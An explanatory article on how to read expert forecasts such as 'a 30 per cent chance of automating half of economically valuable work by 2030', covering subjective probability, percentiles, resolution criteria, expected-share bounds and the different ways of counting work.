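# How to read expert forecasts of how much work AI will automate

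## What does a "30 per cent chance of automating half of economically valuable work by 2030" say?

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) often forecast its effect on work by giving a probability, an amount of work and a date, as in "a 30 per cent chance of automating half of economically valuable work by 2030". A forecast of this kind can be called a compound forecast. The example is invented, but researchers regularly ask for forecasts in much the same form. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, had reached its eighth round by the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

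The example roughly means that someone thinks there is a 30 in 100 chance that, by some date in or near 2030, AI will do, or be able to do, at least half of the work people are paid for. It is less exact than its numbers make it look, because it leaves open whose forecast it is, which date is meant, whether AI must actually do the work or only be able to, and what total the half is taken from.

### Whose 30 per cent

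The 30 per cent might be one researcher's forecast, or it might be an aggregate forecast, a single number computed from many people's answers. An aggregate forecast depends on who was asked. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap*, a survey note from the AI company Anthropic, that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of US workers.

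Those last figures show how many people hold an expectation, without measuring how firmly each person holds it. The 30 per cent in a compound forecast does measure this, and the technical term for it is "subjective probability". Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked economists, AI company staff and others how probable each was. On average, economists gave a 61.4 per cent probability to moderate or rapid progress.

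The 30 per cent is a subjective probability, which means a degree of belief. The more familiar kind of percentage is a frequency. An insurer who expects 30 per cent of young drivers to make a claim, for example, can count the claims afterwards. The automation forecast can't be checked by counting because 2030 will happen only once. Two imaginary tickets show how strong the belief is. The first pays £100 if AI has automated half of economically valuable work by 2030. The second pays £100 if a blindfolded person picks a red ball from an urn of 30 red and 70 white ones. Somebody who sincerely says "30 per cent" should have no preference between the tickets.

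The outcome alone can't prove the forecaster wrong, because a 30 per cent chance means the event may or may not happen. Others can check a long record of forecasts instead. If a forecaster gives 30 per cent to each of a hundred different events, about thirty of them should happen. The match between stated probabilities and results is called calibration. Metaculus, an online platform that collects forecasts from thousands of people, describes probabilities as a measure of the forecasters' uncertainty and scores each forecaster over many questions for this reason.

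A forecast of 0 or 100 per cent is the only kind that looks suspect before the outcome is known. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) describe a survey they ran at three AI conferences in 2018, which asked about near-term milestones such as self-driving cars. They treated any forecast of 0 or 100 per cent as flawed unless the person had inside information, and 41 of their 157 experts gave at least one such forecast.

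A statement about AI and work is much less precise without a probability. In the Fortune article *McKinsey*, Estrada (2026) reported the consulting firm's view that automation could absorb half of US work hours by 2035. This gives a share and a date, but the "could" in the headline is as consistent with a 10 per cent chance as with a 90 per cent one.

### Half of what, and automated how

"Half" here means "at least half", so the 30 per cent covers every outcome from exactly half of the work to all of it. Statisticians call the probability of reaching or passing a threshold an exceedance probability.

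A forecasting question can set its threshold at any level. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's, set it at 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that could do only 89 per cent of an accountant's tasks would not meet that threshold.

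"Economically valuable work" means, roughly, paid work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about "human tasks", which they defined as all the unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do. That definition includes a nanny's work but not the same work done unpaid by a parent. "Currently" limits it to tasks that existed at the time of the survey, so it leaves out work that people invent later. The example forecast has no such definition, and it is unclear whether to add work up by tasks, hours, wages or jobs. Counting tasks can easily give a different result from counting jobs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave their respondents the example of a lawyer, whose job might survive even though AI can do 50 per cent of what a lawyer typically does.

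"Automating" can also mean either that AI is able to do the work or that employers have handed the work over to it. Karger and colleagues told their forecasters that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into firms could delay its use. Someone who hears only the example sentence isn't given this explanation.

Common wrong readings of the sentence are:

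- 15 per cent of work will go by 2030.
- 30 per cent of work will go by 2030.
- 30 per cent of experts say that half of work will go by 2030.
- Half of all jobs will probably go by 2030.

### Medians, percentiles and timelines

Surveys often turn the question round. They fix the probability and ask for the year, and the result is a timeline: a person's or a group's probabilities for when AI will reach some milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute published one for AGI in 2026. The median expert in LEAP gave a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. (These years assume that AGI arrives before 2100 at all, as judged by a majority of the panel, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance.)

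The three years are percentiles. A percentile is the point below which a given percentage of something lies. The 25th percentile of this forecast is 2039, because a quarter of the probability falls in or before that year. Percentiles can also rank people. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to beat the "90th percentile" professional in each occupation, meaning someone who outperforms about 90 in 100 colleagues.

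The median is the 50th percentile, the point with half on either side. Writers on AI forecasts use the word in two ways, often together. It can describe one person's belief: if a forecaster's median year is 2050, she thinks arrival before and after 2050 equally likely. It can also describe the answers of a group. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 170 respondents for the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of a certain kind of advanced AI. The median answer was 2040, which they explain as half of the respondents naming an earlier year and half a later one. The average answer was 2081, because respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the average without affecting the median. "The median expert gives a median of 2050" therefore uses the word in both ways, first for the group and then for the individual.

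### By 2030

"By 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Metaculus gives "before January 1, 2030" as a model of a dated question, which matches the first meaning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the second when they asked about self-driving cars "by the end of" a year.

Whether "by" a year means its start or its end makes little difference when the date is distant, as with an answer of 2040 to the questions Müller and Bostrom asked in 2012 and 2013. From December 2026, however, the start of 2030 is about 37 months away and the end about 49, so reading "by 2030" as the end of the year allows about a third more time.

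A rough calculation shows the effect on the probability. Suppose that in every month in which the event hasn't yet happened, it has the same chance of happening. Then a speaker who means 30 per cent by the end of 2030 should give

$$1 - 0.7^{37/49} \approx 0.24$$

for the start of the year, or 24 per cent. A speaker who means 30 per cent by the start should give about 38 per cent for the end. The equal monthly chance is only a convenience. If AI keeps improving, the later months probably deserve more weight than the earlier ones, and then the gap is wider.

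Recent experience suggests that a few months can matter a good deal. When LEAP's eighth round opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks an AI model could complete with 80 per cent reliability took a human expert about an hour and a half. The median expert in that round expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR added a new Anthropic model to its results at 3.1 hours.

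### Deciding whether it happened

Forecasters write rules in advance, called resolution criteria, for deciding whether the event happened. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract, since two careful people who interpret a question differently are forecasting different things, and one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own.

A forecast's wording can prove unclear even when it seems far more definite than "half of economically valuable work". *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat or another cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", as selling, or even as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle the terms.

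One check on a forecasting question is whether a clairvoyant could give it a definite answer. The test comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and appears in Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. A clairvoyant with a perfect view of the world in 2030 would still have to ask which work to count, how to weigh it, and whether "automated" meant that the work could be automated or that it had been. The question would also need an exact date, and Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* calls for a month, day and year.

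One LEAP question about work comes much closer to passing. As Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reproduces it, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of US work hours will be "assisted by generative AI", as estimated by a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study or a similar study chosen by an expert panel. The question is more precise but narrower, since it covers assistance, which is a good deal less than automation, and its answer will be whatever the study finds.

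### Where the phrase came from

Early surveys asked about a single event. In a poll from the early 1970s that Müller and Bostrom describe, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years remained before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The trouble was that nobody had a settled account of what human-level intelligence in a machine would be. Müller and Bostrom found the term elusive and likely to put respondents off, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine able to practise most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". (Later surveys kept the label and raised the bar to every task.)

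This made the question about work rather than minds, but it was still vague. One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was. The researchers later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. Those could be quite different if a few occupations are very large.

Two texts from 2018 shaped the current vocabulary. That April, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on a new charter from OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That summer, Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran their conference survey on transformative AI, which they defined as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans for 50 per cent or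 more of "economically useful work".

Gruetzemacher and colleagues kept "transformative AI" and all terms like AGI out of their questionnaire. Instead, they asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do 50, 90 or 99 per cent of human tasks at least as well as a typical human. Asking about a share of tasks avoids the question of whether any machine is generally intelligent, because a thousand specialised programs could together do half of all tasks. The researchers also thought that specialists could more easily forecast nearer and more comprehensible scenarios. But respondents still had to judge what a typical human can do, and the researchers chose the figure of one half themselves, noting that the field had no agreed level of change at which AI becomes transformative.

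The example forecast takes "economically valuable work" from OpenAI's definition and "half" from the survey. OpenAI's definition requires AI to be able to outperform people at the work, while the survey's requires AI to have replaced them. OpenAI's also gives no number for "most". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, point out that OpenAI's wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means, but they adopt a very similar definition. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new statement of principles gives AGI less prominence than its charter did.

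## What can be calculated from a single forecast of this kind?

Suppose the forecaster has settled every question of wording, so that only the future remains uncertain. Let $F$ be the share of economically valuable work that AI has automated by the end of 2030, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The example forecast is then an exceedance probability with a threshold of one half:

$$P(F \ge 0.5) = 0.3$$

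A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance that AI will have automated at least half of work is also giving a 70 per cent chance that it will have automated less than half. The forecaster therefore thinks AI is more than twice as likely to fall short of half as to reach it.

The forecast also limits what the same person can consistently say about other thresholds. AI can't automate 60 per cent of work without automating 50 per cent, so the chance of automating 60 per cent can be anything from 0 to 30 per cent. The chance of automating 40 per cent can be anything from 30 to 100 per cent.

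### The expected share

The usual single number for how much work a forecaster expects AI to automate is the expected share, written $E[F]$. It is the average of all the possible shares, weighted by probability. Suppose the forecaster considers 100 versions of 2030 equally likely. In 30 of them AI has automated at least half of work, and in the other 70 it has automated less. The expected share is the average of $F$ over all 100.

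The average is as low as it can be if AI has automated exactly half of work in the 30 versions and none at all in the 70:

$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.15$$

It is highest if AI has automated all work in the 30 versions and only just less than half in the 70:

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

The average can come as close to 0.65 as one likes without reaching it, because in the 70 versions the share has to stay below one half. The expected share is therefore at least 15 per cent and less than 65 per cent. For any probability $p$ below 1 and any threshold $t$, the same reasoning gives

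$$pt \le E[F] < p + (1-p)t$$

With a threshold of one half, the two limits are always 0.5 apart. If a forecaster raised the probability from 30 to 60 per cent, the range would move to between 0.30 and 0.80 but would not get narrower.

Multiplying the 30 per cent probability by a half gives 15 per cent, which is a lower limit on the share of work the forecaster expects AI to automate. The forecaster's average would be exactly 15 per cent only if they believed that AI will automate either exactly half of work or nothing, and it is hard to imagine anyone believing that.

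A more realistic assumption raises the lower limit a good deal. AI can already do some paid work, and the share is unlikely to fall. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5 per cent of human tasks even then. If "automated" means that AI is able to do the work, and if 21.5 per cent is the least that the forecaster thinks possible for 2030, the lower limit becomes

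$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.215 \approx 0.30$$

which is twice the product.

The lower limit can also be used to check whether forecasts are consistent. It implies that the probability of reaching a threshold can't exceed the expected share divided by the threshold, which is known as Markov's inequality. Somebody who expects AI to automate 10 per cent of work on average can give at most a 20 per cent chance (0.1 divided by 0.5) that it will automate at least half. If they give a 30 per cent chance, the two forecasts are inconsistent and they have to revise one of them.

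### Two forecasters who both say 30 per cent

People with very different expectations can give the same forecast. Take two imaginary forecasters, A and B.

A thinks that everything depends on one technical obstacle. If researchers overcome it, AI will automate 90 per cent of work by the end of 2030, and if they don't, 10 per cent. A gives the breakthrough a 30 per cent chance, so A's expected share is

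$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

B expects steady progress and is unsure only about its speed. B's belief roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.095. This puts about two thirds of the probability between 0.355 and 0.545. (A normal distribution strictly runs below 0 and above 1, but here the chance of either is about one in a million.) For any threshold $t$, B's exceedance probability is

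$$P(F \ge t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t - 0.45}{0.095}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, available in any spreadsheet. One half lies 0.53 standard deviations above B's mean, and 30 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

The two forecasters agree at one half and almost nowhere else:

| Threshold | A's chance of reaching it | B's chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
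| 20 per cent of work | 30% | more than 99% |
| 40 per cent of work | 30% | 70% |
| 50 per cent of work | 30% | 30% |
| 60 per cent of work | 30% | 6% |
| 90 per cent of work | 30% | about 0.0001% |

A's answer is the same in every row because A thinks no result between 10 and 90 per cent is possible. For any threshold in that range, A's answer is just the chance that the breakthrough happens. B's answer changes quickly because one half is close to the middle of B's bell curve, where most of the probability lies. Near there, raising the threshold by one percentage point lowers B's answer by almost four points.

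This makes B's forecast very sensitive to the definitions. Suppose that counting work by hours gives a share five points lower than counting it by tasks. AI would then have to automate 55 per cent of tasks to reach half of hours. If B had tasks in mind and the question turns out to be about hours, B's chance falls from 30 to 15 per cent, while A's stays where it was. (A's forecast is just as fragile at a different point. If the threshold is 91 per cent, A's chance is zero.)

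The expected shares, 0.34 for A and 0.45 for B, are also less comparable than they look. B thinks the result will probably be near 0.45, but A is certain it won't be anywhere near 0.34. A government that planned around A's average would be preparing for a future that A rules out. A would advise it to prepare for two separate futures instead.

The distance between a forecast's 25th and 75th percentiles shows how spread out the belief is. For B these are about 0.39 and 0.51, so the middle half of the probability covers 13 per cent of the scale. For A they are 0.1 and 0.9, so it covers 80 per cent. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports the same measure for the combined forecasts on its questions. On 5 December 2026 the site's median was 15 per cent of a question's full range, and the site labels 50 per cent or more "highly uncertain". By that standard B is about as uncertain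 as a typical combined forecast there, and A is extremely uncertain.

### What a few more numbers add

An exceedance probability at a second threshold would have separated A from B immediately. With enough thresholds, it is possible to draw the whole exceedance curve, with the threshold along the bottom and the chance of reaching it up the side. The curve starts at 1, since the share is certain to be at least zero, and can only fall or stay level from there. The area under it is the expected share:

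$$E[F] = \int_0^1 P(F \ge t)\,dt$$

A's curve, for example, is 1 up to a threshold of 0.1 and 0.3 from there to 0.9. The area under it is $0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.34$, the same as before.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts for three points on such a curve, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median answers were 9, 18 and 28 per cent. As exceedance probabilities, these are a 75 per cent chance of at least 9 per cent of hours, a 50 per cent chance of at least 18 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of at least 28 per cent. On these figures, the chance that AI will assist at least half of all hours can't be more than 25 per cent, although nobody asked the experts about that share.

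Three points also narrow the range for the expected share. Somebody who held exactly these beliefs would have to expect at least

$$0.09 \times 0.75 + 0.09 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 0.25 \approx 0.14$$

because the curve stays at or above 0.75 for the first 9 points of the scale, at or above 0.5 for the next 9, and at or above 0.25 for the 10 after that. The upper limit, worked out the same way, is about 0.39. The range is 25 points wide, half the width that a single probability for one half allows. Most of what remains comes from the top of the scale: 18 of the 39 points in the upper limit depend on the possibility that, if AI assists more than 28 per cent of hours, it assists all of them. A 90th or 95th percentile would remove much of that.

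(The three answers are medians that Murphy and colleagues took separately across the panel, so it is possible that no single expert holds all three.)

### A surface of share, date and probability

All these calculations keep the date at the end of 2030. A forecaster who believes something about 2030 presumably also believes something about 2029 and 2035, so the complete forecast has a probability for every combination of share and date. If $F_d$ is the share automated by date $d$, the complete forecast is the function

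$$S(t, d) = P(F_d \ge t)$$

Each combination of share and date has its own probability. The example forecast gives only one of these probabilities, 0.3, for a share of one half at the end of 2030.

Most published forecasts are slices through this landscape. A slice at one date, across all shares, is an exceedance curve like A's or B's, and a slice at one share, across all dates, is a timeline. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* summarises a timeline for full automation in two points: surveyed experts gave a 20 per cent chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and 80 per cent by 2103. A report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, compares two shares by examining how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020,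 and AI that could automate all of them.

A reader can also follow a contour, along which the probability stays fixed while the share and the date change. LEAP's median forecasts for AI-assisted work hours form the 50 per cent contour. They rise from 4 per cent of hours in 2025 to 8 per cent in 2027 (as reproduced by Manifold) and 18 per cent in 2030. The forecasts also become more spread out. When Murphy and colleagues pooled them, the standard deviation was 5.7 percentage points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. A small change in the threshold share therefore changes the probability less at later dates.

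The height can never increase as the share grows. It can never decrease as the date gets later either, provided that work stays automated once AI has taken it over. (Employers could in principle give work back to people. The rule still holds if the question is whether AI has reached the share at any time up to the date.)

Under these two rules, anyone who makes the example forecast must give at least a 30 per cent chance that AI will automate half of work by 2035, and at least a 30 per cent chance that it will automate 40 per cent by then. They can give no more than a 30 per cent chance that it will automate 60 per cent by 2028. But the forecast puts no limit on the chance of 60 per cent by 2035. The higher share lowers the probability and the later date raises it, and the forecast doesn't show which effect is larger.

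### A survey that measured several points

Unlike most surveys, the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected forecasts for several shares of work, dates and probabilities together. Its figures are now out of date, but they show what a fuller forecast looks like and how hard it is to keep one consistent.

The researchers approached randomly chosen attendees at two large machine-learning and AI conferences in Stockholm that July, and at a smaller one on human-level AI in Prague that August. They collected 406 email addresses and received 203 responses, 164 of them complete (119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague).

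Respondents first estimated the percentage of human tasks that AI could feasibly do at the time, in five years and in ten. They then gave the number of years until AI systems would be able to do a certain share of tasks, with a probability of 10, 50 and 90 per cent. These are the median answers, with dates counted from the middle of 2018:

| Share of human tasks | 10 per cent chance | 50 per cent chance | 90 per cent chance |
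|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5 years (2023) | 10 years (2028) | 28.5 years (2047) |
| 90 per cent | 10 years (2028) | 25 years (2043) | 50 years (2068) |
| 99 per cent | 25 years (2043) | 50 years (2068) | 99 years (2117) |

The table covers many separate AI systems that share the tasks. Respondents expected a single, broadly capable system to take somewhat longer to manage 90 per cent of tasks, and gave it an even chance of doing so within 32.5 years, or by around the start of 2051.

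Each row gives a timeline for automating one share of tasks. Some dates appear in more than one row, so you can also compare shares at the same date. The median answers give an even chance that half of tasks will be automated by 2028, and a 10 per cent chance that 90 per cent will be. By 2068, they give a 90 per cent chance for 90 per cent of tasks and an even chance for 99 per cent.

The end of 2030 is about twelve and a half years after the survey, between the dates for a 50 and a 90 per cent chance in the top row. The median answers therefore imply a more than 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do half of human tasks by then. A straight line between the two dates gives about 55 per cent. Anyone who puts the chance at 30 per cent today, and is referring to what AI will be able to do, is giving a lower figure than the 2018 answers imply.

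A different group of experts would have produced a different forecast. *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), the journal version of the survey, reports that attendees of the Prague conference gave an even chance of AI reaching 90 per cent of tasks after 15 years, or by 2033. The whole sample's figure was 25 years, or 2043.

The journal version's summary also differs from the table in one place. It gives a median of 15 years for a 10 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 99 per cent of tasks, while the earlier version gives 25 years for many systems and 30 for a single one. The summary's figure might come from the earlier version's 15 years for a single system able to do 90 per cent of tasks. Either way, this part of the table deserves less trust than the rest.

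#### Shares and years that don't quite fit

Respondents' answers about shares and years should describe the same beliefs. When asked for shares, the median respondent said 40 per cent of tasks in five years and 60 per cent in ten. A straight line between those answers reaches 50 per cent after about seven and a half years, at the end of 2025 or the start of 2026. When asked for years, the median respondent said it would take ten years to have an even chance of reaching 50 per cent of tasks.

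How serious this is depends on what respondents meant by 60 per cent, because the researchers asked for a single number without specifying a median or an average. If respondents meant a median, they thought there was a one-half chance that the share after ten years would be at least 60 per cent. But according to the answers about years, the chance of at least 50 per cent was also one half. One person could hold both beliefs only by ruling out every share from 50 per cent up to 60, which is implausible.

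Using group medians doesn't explain it either. If at least half of the respondents put the ten-year share at 60 per cent or more, at least half should have expected even odds of reaching 50 per cent within the ten years. The median date for 50 per cent should then normally have been less than ten years away.

Suppose instead that respondents meant an average. The table's two answers about 2028, a 50 per cent chance of at least half of tasks and a 10 per cent chance of at least 90 per cent, are consistent with an expected share anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71, so 0.60 is possible but on the high side. If the outcomes below 50 per cent, between 50 and 90, and above 90 averaged the midpoint of each band, the expected share would be 0.50.

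Some of the gap may come from a preference for round numbers such as ten years. Some may come from the form of the question, since experts answer differently when asked for a year than when asked for a figure for a fixed year. In the 2018 survey, experts gave more cautious answers when they supplied years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found the opposite. Respondents who supplied years gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance within 40 years, while those who supplied probabilities gave it only a 30 per cent chance over the same period.

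The years are probably the better guide to what the 2018 respondents believed, because they came with three probabilities each. Each answer about shares was a single number covering the whole range of possibilities, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought these answers had "minimal value for quantitative forecasting".

### Multiplying conditional forecasts

Some forecasts hold only if another event happens first. These are conditional forecasts, and a reader has to combine them with the probability of the condition to get an overall chance. For two events $X$ and $Y$, the rule is

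$$P(X \text{ and } Y) = P(X) \times P(Y \mid X)$$

where $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of $Y$ if $X$ happens.

Forecasts about AI and work often have this structure, even when it is left unstated. Karger and colleagues describe forecasts of AI's economic effects as joint forecasts, because they depend both on what AI becomes able to do and on how widely the economy adopts it. AI can't be doing half of all work unless it is able to, so the chance that it will be doing half is the chance that it will be able to, multiplied by the chance that employers will have handed the work over if it is. Karger and colleagues asked experts for the probability of each scenario of AI progress and, separately, for forecasts of economic growth and employment assuming that the scenario had come true. They found that experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from differing views of AI's effects,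 rather than of AI progress.

The LEAP forecast for artificial general intelligence provides a numerical example. The median expert's even chance by 2050 assumed that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely, so the overall chance by 2050 is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

or 40 per cent. (The figure is approximate for the panel as a whole, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the experts' own products.)

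The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for this result includes "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but the condition appears only in the text below. A reader who stops at the heading will take 2050 as the date with even odds, but the true date is later, because the conditional probability must reach 62.5 per cent for its product with 0.8 to be 50 per cent. The experts' conditional forecast reached 75 per cent by 2065, so a straight line from 50 per cent in 2050 puts even odds at around 2057.

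The opposite mistake is to apply the condition twice. The 40 per cent already accounts for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, so multiplying it by 0.8 again would give 32 per cent, which is too low.

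## What counts as half of economically valuable work?

The share of work that AI has automated, $F$, depends on how one counts work. The same AI can automate half of an economy's work by one count and much less than half by another, even when everyone agrees about what it can do. The calculations so far left this out and treated $F$ as a number somebody could look up at the end of 2030.

An imaginary economy has 100 people. Twenty are clerks who earn £30,000 a year, sixty are carers who earn the same, and twenty are engineers who earn £120,000. Each job has ten equally long tasks, and no two jobs share a task. AI can do eight of the clerks' tasks, two of the carers' and five of the engineers'.

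The economy has 30 distinct tasks and AI can do 15 of them, which is 50 per cent. Counting hours gives a lower figure, because most people are carers and AI can do little of a carer's work:

$$\frac{20 \times 0.8 + 60 \times 0.2 + 20 \times 0.5}{100} = 0.38$$

Counting wages gives a figure in between. The wage bill is £4.8 million, half of which goes to the engineers, and the tasks that AI can do account for £2.04 million, or 42.5 per cent. If we count whole jobs instead, the share is zero, because every job has at least one task among its ten that AI cannot do.

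The counts also respond differently to progress. Suppose AI becomes able to do two more tasks, both from the same job:

| | Distinct tasks | Hours | Wage bill | Whole jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 38% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Two more clerks' tasks | 57% | 42% | 45% | 20% |
| Two more carers' tasks | 57% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two more engineers' tasks | 57% | 42% | 52.5% | 0% |

The count of distinct tasks is the least informative of the four, because it is the same in the last three rows even though the consequences for the people in this economy would be very different. The words "economically valuable" suggest counting wages, which roughly measure what employers think an hour of work is worth. But in a wage count, one engineer's hour counts as much as four carers' hours, so hours are a better measure for somebody who wants to know how much of people's working lives AI could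 take over.

Output is harder to count, because it includes profits as well as wages. If the engineers' employer makes a profit of £2.4 million and the other employers make none, output is £7.2 million. Dividing each job's output equally among its tasks then puts AI's share at 45 per cent. But the equal division is arbitrary, because even if an AI plans a carer's visits well, the patient gets little care if the carer can't help them out of bed.

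### What belongs in the total

A forecast about "work" might cover one country or the whole world. Suppose the example also includes a second country, where 400 farm workers earn £3,000 a year and AI can do one tenth of their work. AI's share of hours across the two countries is then 15.6 per cent, down from 38 per cent in the first country alone. Its share of wages falls much less, from 42.5 to 36 per cent, because the farm workers earn so little. Low pay also makes it harder for AI to be cheaper than a person.

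The choice between office work and all work matters at least as much. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rated how well today's robots can perform the tasks in US jobs. According to a Korean news report on the study, 최 (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, physical tasks take up 46 per cent of US working time. The remaining 54 per cent doesn't need a body, so half of it is only 27 per cent of all work. If robots did nothing, other AI systems would have to do about 93 per cent of non-physical work (0.50 divided by 0.54) to reach half of the total.

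Anthropic found that robots can already perform about three quarters of physical tasks, which make up 34 per cent of all working hours. The share was high for driving and warehouse jobs and low for nursing and general repair. But robots can do most of these tasks only in limited settings. As 최 explains, the researchers sorted the tasks into those a robot can do only in a place designed for it, such as an assembly line, those it can do in a fairly orderly place, such as a warehouse, and those it can do somewhere unpredictable, such as a road.

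The total can also change between the day a forecast is made and the date it is about. Suppose that by 2030 another 25 people in the first country have jobs that don't exist today, and AI can do none of their work. AI's share of hours drops from 38 to 30.4 per cent, even though it can still do everything it could before. The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only tasks that already existed.

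A fixed list goes out of date. AI could eventually do everything on a list from 2026 while everybody worked full time on tasks that aren't on it. Updating the list every year is worse, at least if it includes only what people still do for pay. Any task that AI takes over completely then drops off the list, so the measured share might hardly rise however much work AI takes on. For a forecast that runs only to 2030, the fixed list is the better choice.

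### How long each task takes

Real tasks differ in length, and nobody has timed them all. Researchers who study automation in the US mostly rely on O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. It records how often workers do a task and how important they think it is, but not how long it takes.

Earlier studies therefore used substitutes for time, which *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reviews. Some weighted tasks by importance and others partly by frequency. The best-known study of jobs' exposure to AI gave each task that O\*NET labels "core" a weight of 1 and each "supplemental" task a weight of 0.5. Such weights can be poor guides to time. Barbers rate both cleaning their instruments and cutting hair as important, but they presumably spend much longer cutting hair.

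Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the daily time for a task as

$$s = w \times \bar{f}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average number of times a worker does the task in a day and $w$ is how long it takes each time. O\*NET's surveys supplied the frequencies. For the lengths, the researchers first tried asking a language model directly, but its answers added up to more hours than people work. They then asked it only which of two tasks takes longer, for every pair of tasks in an occupation, and turned the answers into a ranking. Finally, they calculated a set of lengths that followed the ranking and filled a seven-hour day.

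In 64 per cent of the 876 occupations, no set of lengths met all the conditions, so the researchers had to drop part of the ranking. They checked their results against the rankings of ten or eleven workers in each of five occupations. The method agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical individual worker did, which is encouraging, but this is a small check for nearly 18,000 estimates.

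Estimates of the time workers spend on each task can greatly change how exposed an occupation appears. By the core-and-supplemental method, 44 per cent of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, meaning roughly that AI could halve the time they take. But these tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records, fill only 16 per cent of the therapist's working time. For actuaries, 37 per cent of tasks are highly exposed, but they fill 89 per cent of working time because actuaries spend most of the day analysing statistics and calculating premiums.

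Weighting tasks by time lowered the exposed share in most occupations but raised it in the most exposed ones. It also moved 11 occupations out of the 25 most exposed. Nine of those were clerical or customer service jobs, which involve many quick tasks that AI could speed up.

In the imaginary economy, the same correction lowers AI's share of all hours from 38 to 30 per cent if the eight tasks that AI can do for the clerks fill only 40 per cent of their day.

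### How well, how reliably and how cheaply

Once the total is settled, there has to be a bar for saying that AI "can do" a task. The "typical human" of Gruetzemacher and colleagues and of Müller and Bostrom is, taken literally, a low bar for skilled work, since a typical human can't set a broken leg or draft a contract. Respondents probably had a typical worker in the occupation in mind. Later surveys on high-level machine intelligence asked for machines that work better and more cheaply than people, which raises the quality bar and adds one for cost. (LEAP's 90th-percentile bar for AGI is stricter still about quality.)

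A small change in the quality required can move the result from one side of one half to the other. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade AI's attempts at tasks from their own occupations. The researchers selected O\*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 attempted them. The workers, who didn't know the answers came from AI, gave more than 60,000 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

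Evaluators judged 60 per cent of the answers good enough to use without any edits. They rated 49.7 per cent at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent better than an average worker's. All three figures describe the same answers, and a forecaster could defend using any of the three standards to define what AI "can do".

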